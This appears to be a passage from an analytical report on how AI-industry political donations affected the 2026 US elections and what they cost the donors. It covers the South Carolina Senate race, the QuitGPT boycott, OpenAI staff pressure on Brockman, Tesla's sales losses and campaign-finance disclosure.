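Cuomo lost a large early lead in the polls while Fix the City was advertising heavily. But Mamdani had started the campaign almost unknown, so he had the most to gain as voters paid attention. Cuomo also had problems unrelated to his donors, including his resignation as governor in 2021 after the state attorney general found that he had sexually harassed 11 women, which he denied.

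New Yorkers have often elected candidates funded by very rich people, although no mayoral race is directly comparable. Bloomberg spent more than $100 million of his own money to win a third term in 2009. Eric Adams narrowly won the 2021 Democratic primary with help from a super PAC funded by hedge fund managers. In the 2026 primary for Manhattan's 12th District, Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, who won. If Bloomberg's money had put off New York Democrats in 2025, it should have hurt Lasher a year later, although Manhattan's voters are richer and older than the city's as a whole.

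The rich donors who spent $25 million to stop Mamdani probably helped him make his case that the rich have too much power. Even so, Cuomo might not have done better without their money.

### "Data Center Darline"

South Carolina's 2026 Senate race comes closest to testing the effect of AI money itself. Senator Lindsey Graham died in July, and Trump persuaded the governor to appoint Graham's sister Darline, a political newcomer, to the seat. She won the Republican nomination for a full term in August. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her: Leading the Future's American Mission, and Building the Future, which promotes data centres.

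Annie Andrews, the Democrat, attacked her opponent over the money and called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998.

The swing against the Republicans was very large. The earlier margins in the table come from Silverman and Frank, in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*. The figure for Alan Wilson, the Republican candidate for governor, is based on early returns that Gioino (2026) reports in *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*.

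| South Carolina election | Republican lead |
|---|---|
| Lindsey Graham for the Senate, 2020 | 10.3 points |
| Trump for president, 2024 | 17.9 points |
| Alan Wilson for governor, 2026 | About 6 points |
| Darline Graham for the Senate, 2026 | –4.4 points |

Graham did about 22 points worse than Trump had done two years earlier. Wilson, a Republican on the same ballot, did about 12 points worse. So more than half of the swing against Graham also occurred against Wilson, who was not the target of Andrews's nickname. The other ten points were specific to Graham, and are probably the most she lost because of the AI money.

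Other problems account for part of those ten points. Graham struggled to unite her party after a bitter primary, and questions about her inexperience and grasp of national security followed her throughout the campaign, according to *Annie Andrews pulls off stunning Senate upset in South Carolina* (Hunter, 2026). Many Republicans resented that she owed the seat to her family name, and some organised a write-in campaign for Ralph Norman, the congressman she had beaten. Andrews, a paediatrician, campaigned mainly on health care and won endorsements from two former governors.

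The write-in campaign alone did not decide the result. All the other candidates and write-ins together took 2.2% of the vote, and Graham would still have lost with all of those votes. But CJ Westfall, a local Republican chairman and critic of Graham's primary campaign, had told CNN in October that he expected Wilson to win by 10 to 12 points and Graham by only two to four. The gap he predicted between their margins was close to the actual gap.

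The AI money would have had to move a net 2.2% of voters from Graham to Andrews to lose her the seat, which would account for a little under half of the gap between her and Wilson. This is possible, because Andrews repeated the nickname in a close race and data centres were unpopular. But so many Republicans already had other reasons to abandon Graham that the AI money is not the most natural explanation for her loss.

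Senate races elsewhere suggest the same conclusion. Republicans lost seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, where White found far less AI money or none. The last column compares the 2026 results with Trump's 2024 lead, giving the actual swing for South Carolina and the minimum swing needed for a Democratic win in the other states.

| State | Trump's lead in 2024 | AI money for the Republican in 2026 | Swing to the Democrats |
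|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 18 points | $4.1–4.8 million | 22 points |
| Kansas | 16 points | $81,000 | More than 16 points |
| Texas | 14 points | None listed | More than 14 points |
| Iowa | 13 points | $171,000 | More than 13 points |

Texas is the weakest comparison because the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, had survived an impeachment trial and cryptocurrency groups spent $1.4 million on the race. Kansas is more useful because it is almost as Republican as South Carolina and the AI money there was trivial.

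The money may also have hurt the Republicans by influencing their choice of nominee. White's figure of nearly $4.1 million includes spending on the primary runoff, in which Graham beat Norman by less than five points. If AI donors helped her win, they may have given the party a weaker nominee, which would have damaged it even if no voter had known about the spending.

### Party, data centres and donors in November 2026

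Voters did not reject every candidate backed by AI money. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 supporting Congressman Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4%, Sataua reports. In Montana, Leading the Future supported Republican Aaron Flint, who conceded after trailing by about six points. Democrats won both races, with Leading the Future's support in Florida and against its candidate in Montana.

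There is also little evidence of a general revolt against rich donors. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Musk's choice in Texas lost and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But all three losers were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. A proposed wealth tax in California, which gave voters a direct way to act against billionaires, was trailing in the early count the day after the vote.

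Anger at data centres is better documented. Stan reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures held on the same day as the congressional elections. Ballot measures carry no party labels, so a swing to the Democrats cannot easily explain such a lopsided result. However, the places that held these votes may have been unusually hostile to data centres, since opponents are more likely to force a vote where a project is already controversial.

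*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their choice for Congress. The issue may not have changed their choice, because many of these voters would have voted for the same party anyway.

Voters can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, water or noise without knowing or caring who funds a super PAC. They could reject a candidate who supports data centres even if that candidate took no AI money, and might forgive one who took it but opposes data centres. Andrews's nickname combined the complaints about data centres and AI money, so her victory doesn't show how much each one mattered.

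The donations and the anger may still have reinforced each other. Axios found in June that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. That would have worked against donors whose own advertisements avoided the subject. But electricity bills and new construction sites also made AI more visible, including in places where the super PACs spent nothing.

The race most likely to show an effect of AI money, rather than of party, was for a House seat in Los Angeles. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive challenger in what the news outlet Punchbowl called an "AI proxy battle", according to In These Times. A national swing towards the Democrats cannot explain his defeat, because he is a Democrat himself. But the phrase "proxy battle" suggests that AI money was involved on both sides, and Gomez had nearly lost to challengers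 from his left before.

Leading the Future seems to have worried that its support would hurt candidates. In These Times, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that the network cut back its spending weeks before the election for that reason. It has its own polling, so it should be a good judge of that risk. But it still supported Graham in the most closely watched race it entered.

### Pledges to refuse AI money

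Candidates who expect a backlash can promise not to take the money. In their In These Times article, two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action claim that refusing technology companies' money helped several candidates win. One of their main examples is Will Lawrence, who campaigned for AI accountability and defeated the Republican Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th District. Barrett had taken contributions from technology executives and voted to stop states from regulating AI.

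But Barrett had won by less than four points in 2024, so a modest national swing would have been enough to unseat him. The organisers also calculate that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives. Incumbents in danger raise more money than those in safe seats, and most of the incumbents in danger in 2026 were Republicans, so the recipients might have lost just as often if they had returned the money.

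A fair test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, some of whom had pledged to refuse AI money. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the candidates who refuse the money tend to be those AI donors would never have supported. They give up nothing by refusing, and they differ from other candidates in their views as well as their funding.

Abby Wood, a law professor who studies how voters respond to campaign finance transparency, notes that candidates from Donald Trump to Elizabeth Warren rejected dark money in primaries but accepted it, or planned to, in the general election. They seem to have thought that rejecting it would help with committed primary voters, but that by November the money would help them more.

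A pledge also covers only money that the candidate controls. A super PAC can spend millions without the candidate's permission, even if the candidate publicly asks it to stay away.

In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group advertised on television, radio or the internet, the candidate who benefited would give half the cost to a charity of the other's choice. Brown paid twice, and outside groups mostly stayed off the air. Warren won, but both candidates had signed, so her victory does not show whether voters reward a candidate for refusing outside help. The agreement worked because outside ads would cost the candidate they were meant to help, a penalty that a candidate who makes the promise alone cannot impose on an opponent.

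## What political spending costs the donors

Customers and employees can punish a company for its leaders' politics without waiting for an election. Researchers have measured this best at Tesla, Elon Musk's car company.

### Tesla's lost sales

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Musk's politics reduced Tesla's sales, using monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in US counties from March 2020 to April 2025. The researchers reasoned that Tesla's ageing models and new competitors should reduce sales to buyers of both parties, while anger at Musk should mostly reduce sales to Democrats, so any damage from his politics should be greatest in Democratic counties. They set the turning point at October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

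Tesla had already been gaining buyers faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones, so a simple comparison of sales before and after that date would be misleading. The researchers dealt with this in two ways.

The first was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued. Until October 2022, monthly Tesla purchases in an entirely Democratic county were growing, relative to an entirely Republican one, by 0.147 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards they shrank by 0.048 a month, so the trend changed by 0.195. This gives:

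Teslas lost in a month = 0.195 × m × D × V/10,000

Here m is the number of months since October 2022, D is the Democratic share of the vote and V is the number of vehicles registered in the county. A county with 500,000 vehicles and a 60% Democratic vote would have lost about 176 sales in April 2025.

In the second method, the researchers compared Tesla's sales with those of other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. This removes the effect of anything that made Democrats keener on such cars in general. But when someone buys a rival's car instead of a Tesla, Tesla loses a sale and the rival gains one, which widens the gap by two, so the researchers halved the result.

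| October 2022 to April 2025 | Continuing the earlier trend | Comparing with rival cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla sales lost | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| As a share of Tesla's actual sales | 67% | 83% |
| Rivals' extra sales, as a share of their actual sales | 17% | 22% |

Industry analysts were sceptical of losses this large, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla sold about 671,000 cars in the United States in 2023, its best year. The higher estimate implies that it would have sold about 1.1 million a year without Musk's political foray. Kenneth Gillingham told Axios that the company could have produced that many.

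Demand might also have slowed first in Democratic counties regardless of what Musk did, since many people there who wanted a Tesla already had one. The comparison with rival cars corrects for this only if demand for those cars slowed in the same way. The study is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A YouGov poll that it cites supports the direction. In March 2025, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not have a Tesla or would not consider one. Among Republican voters, 7% said he put them off and 3% said he attracted them.

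The study measures Musk's political conduct as a whole, including his mass layoffs and looser moderation at Twitter, about $300 million in donations to Republicans in the 2024 election, and his leadership of the Trump administration's cuts to government. Tesla's sales in Democratic counties began to weaken soon after he bought Twitter, long before most of those donations. The decline seems to have sped up in late 2024, but by then Musk was also campaigning for Trump in person.

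Most AI donors should expect a much smaller loss. Few are as famous as Musk, and Tesla was unusually exposed because Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to buy its cars. Nvidia sells its AI chips mainly to other companies, which care more about the chips' performance than about Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

OpenAI is more exposed than Nvidia, because many of its customers are individuals who can cancel a subscription in minutes. In early February 2026, activists began a campaign, QuitGPT, urging people to cancel and switch to other chatbots. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the group Psst.org, the organisers say the campaign was prompted by the $25 million Greg Brockman and his wife had given to MAGA Inc.

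Estimates of the QuitGPT campaign's size vary widely. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports the organisers' claim that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges, but adds that the numbers are hard to verify. Futurism puts the number of supporters at more than 700,000. Psst.org had not verified the organisers' figures.

Neither number is a count of cancelled subscriptions. The pledges include people who only promised to cancel later, and supporters could take part just by spreading the word on social media.

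If each person had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would lose about $4 million a year from 17,000 cancellations and $168 million from 700,000, nearly seven times the Brockmans' gift. Even 700,000 people would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's audience, which had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview with Sam Altman. ChatGPT remained very widely used, but the boycott could still have cost OpenAI a noticeable amount of money.

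People also had other reasons to leave. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* lists the donation as one of several grievances. Organisers objected to OpenAI's work for federal agencies, particularly a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool that the immigration agency ICE was using. Then, on 27 February, OpenAI announced its agreement with the Defense Department. Altman later told staff that he had handled the deal badly, according to *Raving Against the Machine*.

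Someone who cancelled in March may therefore have been protesting about the military rather than MAGA Inc. Cancellations between early February and 27 February would be better evidence of the donation's effect, though some of those users may have left because OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, around the same time.

The boycott also singled out one donor among many. Google and Meta, which offer rival chatbots, both gave to Trump's inauguration, though much less than the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. A customer avoiding every company linked to Trump's fundraising would have had few leading chatbots to choose from.

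### Pressure from OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's employees had a clearer effect on political giving than its customers did. The employees objected mainly to a different gift, the $25 million that the Brockmans had given to Leading the Future. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation.

The super PAC had announced that the couple would give $50 million in all. It expected the second half in the first quarter of 2026, but that money did not arrive (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a public statement about the company's politics (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*).

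OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and had no employee-funded PAC. It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also criticised astroturfing, which means disguising an organised campaign as a grassroots one.

Ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. He had no plans to give more. This became public only when the New York Times reported the message on 30 September. In July, a group of employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

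The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. His own message supports this, since he cited the distraction to staff as a reason for his regret. But he may have had doubts of his own, because the second gift was already overdue by then, and in May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

The missing $25 million equals a third of what Leading the Future had raised by the end of March. The shortfall probably did not change the network's election campaign much, because Leading the Future did not spend all the money it had. The super PAC also bore this loss instead of OpenAI, and any harm to OpenAI itself is harder to measure. QuitGPT's organisers mention "big employee resignations" since their launch, but those employees may have left for reasons unrelated to political donations.

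Shareholders have less power over this kind of spending. At a public company, they can propose a resolution asking it to disclose or limit its political spending, which could cover gifts such as Nvidia's to the ballroom. But a resolution cannot stop an executive from giving personally, as the Brockmans and Altman did, and a private firm such as Andreessen Horowitz has no public shareholders to propose one.

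### When a secret gift becomes public

If political spending usually damaged a company, its value should fall when a secret donation becomes public. Guedhami, Knill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Going Dark*, using three leaks of donor lists from dark money groups. They compared companies named in the leaks with similar companies that were not, from two years before each leak to two years after.

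They measured valuation by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

| Group | Leak | Main political activity | Change in donors' valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 2011 | Supporting favoured politicians | +2.8% |
| Republican Governors' Public Policy Committee | 2014 | Supporting favoured politicians | +7.7% |
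| Americans for Job Security | 2019 | Attack advertisements | –14.1% |

When the researchers analysed the leaks together, valuations rose by 3.7% for donors to the first two groups and fell by 14.4% for donors to the third. The paper's abstract gives 3.7% as the average for exposed companies, but the detailed results show that this figure excludes donors to the third group.

A rise in a company's share price after its political spending is exposed suggests that investors care more about its newly revealed political connections than about any embarrassment. They seem to expect these connections to be profitable, though they could be wrong. The researchers think donors to attack advertisements suffered because they faced damage to their reputations and possible retaliation from the politicians they had attacked.

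The second explanation has some support from the share prices of companies that had openly given mostly to Democrats. These companies gained when Joe Biden won the presidency in November 2020, except for those exposed as donors to Americans for Job Security, which had spent $15 million attacking Barack Obama while Biden was vice president. Exposure also did more harm to companies whose secret donations conflicted with their public ones. An AI company that advertises its support for regulation while secretly funding its opponents would fit that description.

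The 14% fall is still hard to attribute entirely to the 2019 leak. For a company worth $10 billion, it would mean losing about $1.4 billion because its donations to a single group were exposed. Only one of the three groups specialised in attack advertisements, so anything else unusual about its donors could explain the difference. The two years after the leak also included the start of the pandemic, which affected industries very differently.

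Shares in companies that donated to the American Legislative Exchange Council lost value in the days around the leak, but the companies' valuations rose over the following two years. Investors may have overreacted at first, or the later rise may have had other causes.

The closest AI example is Nvidia's anonymous gift to the White House ballroom, which a leak revealed. Because the gift supported the president and did not fund attacks, the study's findings suggest it would do little damage. Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Alex Bores more closely resembles Americans for Job Security's work, but official filings had already named the network's main donors, so investors had no secret to discover.

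Companies also changed how much they disclosed about their political spending after their donations were exposed. Donors to the Republican governors' group, whose valuations had risen, improved their scores on an index of political disclosure, while donors to Americans for Job Security disclosed less. A leak can therefore lead a company to hide later donations more carefully.

### How donors responded

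In October 2026 Altman told Politico that AI companies' spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. He did not think money in politics would make people like AI more, and he complained that many in the industry did not understand the public's concerns, according to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the article. 虎嗅网 reports that he had stopped giving to political candidates himself.

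Altman was judging whether the money had improved public opinion of AI, but Leading the Future spent it mainly to get friendlier members of Congress. A super PAC can help elect them without making its industry popular. The Campaign Legal Center points out that oil and drug companies have spent lavishly on elections and lobbying for decades, so they presumably find it worthwhile even when many voters dislike them.

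He also had reasons to keep his distance from the super PACs. OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly joining Anthropic in supporting new safety requirements, which put the company at odds with some of Leading the Future's other backers. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had told Altman in June that he opposed the industry's growing election spending.

Bores agreed with Altman that the spending had not helped the industry's image. He told The Intercept that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

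Soon after the vote, executives tried to win over the public in interviews with the Wall Street Journal. Brockman drew on the history of sugar beet factories, and Meta's Dina Powell McCormick called data centre workers heroes. Shultz (2026), in *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*, found this condescending and noted that Trump's supporters in the technology industry had not immediately disavowed him. Leading the Future can keep operating for some time without new donations.

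### What Congress could change

Congress could cap the donations or require more disclosure. A cap on gifts to super PACs would conflict with *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit in 2024, but a federal court blocked it in 2025. Disclosure rules are more legally secure, since the Supreme Court upheld them in *Citizens United*.

The House passed the For the People Act in March 2021, but it failed in the Senate. The bill would have banned corporate gifts to inaugural committees and limited each individual to $50,000. Under it, Google, Meta and Nvidia could not have given to Trump's second inauguration, and Altman and Tim Cook could have given only a twentieth of what they gave. The limit would not have applied to the Brockmans' gifts to super PACs.

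The bill would also have made nonprofits that spend on elections name donors who gave $10,000 or more. That would have affected Public First more than Leading the Future, whose main donors are already public. Anthropic's gifts might not have been disclosed, because the bill exempted donors who barred a group from using their money on elections. Voters would still have learned who supplied most of the money that Public First's nonprofit passed to its super PACs.

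Democrats could reintroduce such a bill when they take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. The next inauguration is in January 2029, so Congress would have about two years to set a limit before another president-elect starts asking companies for money.
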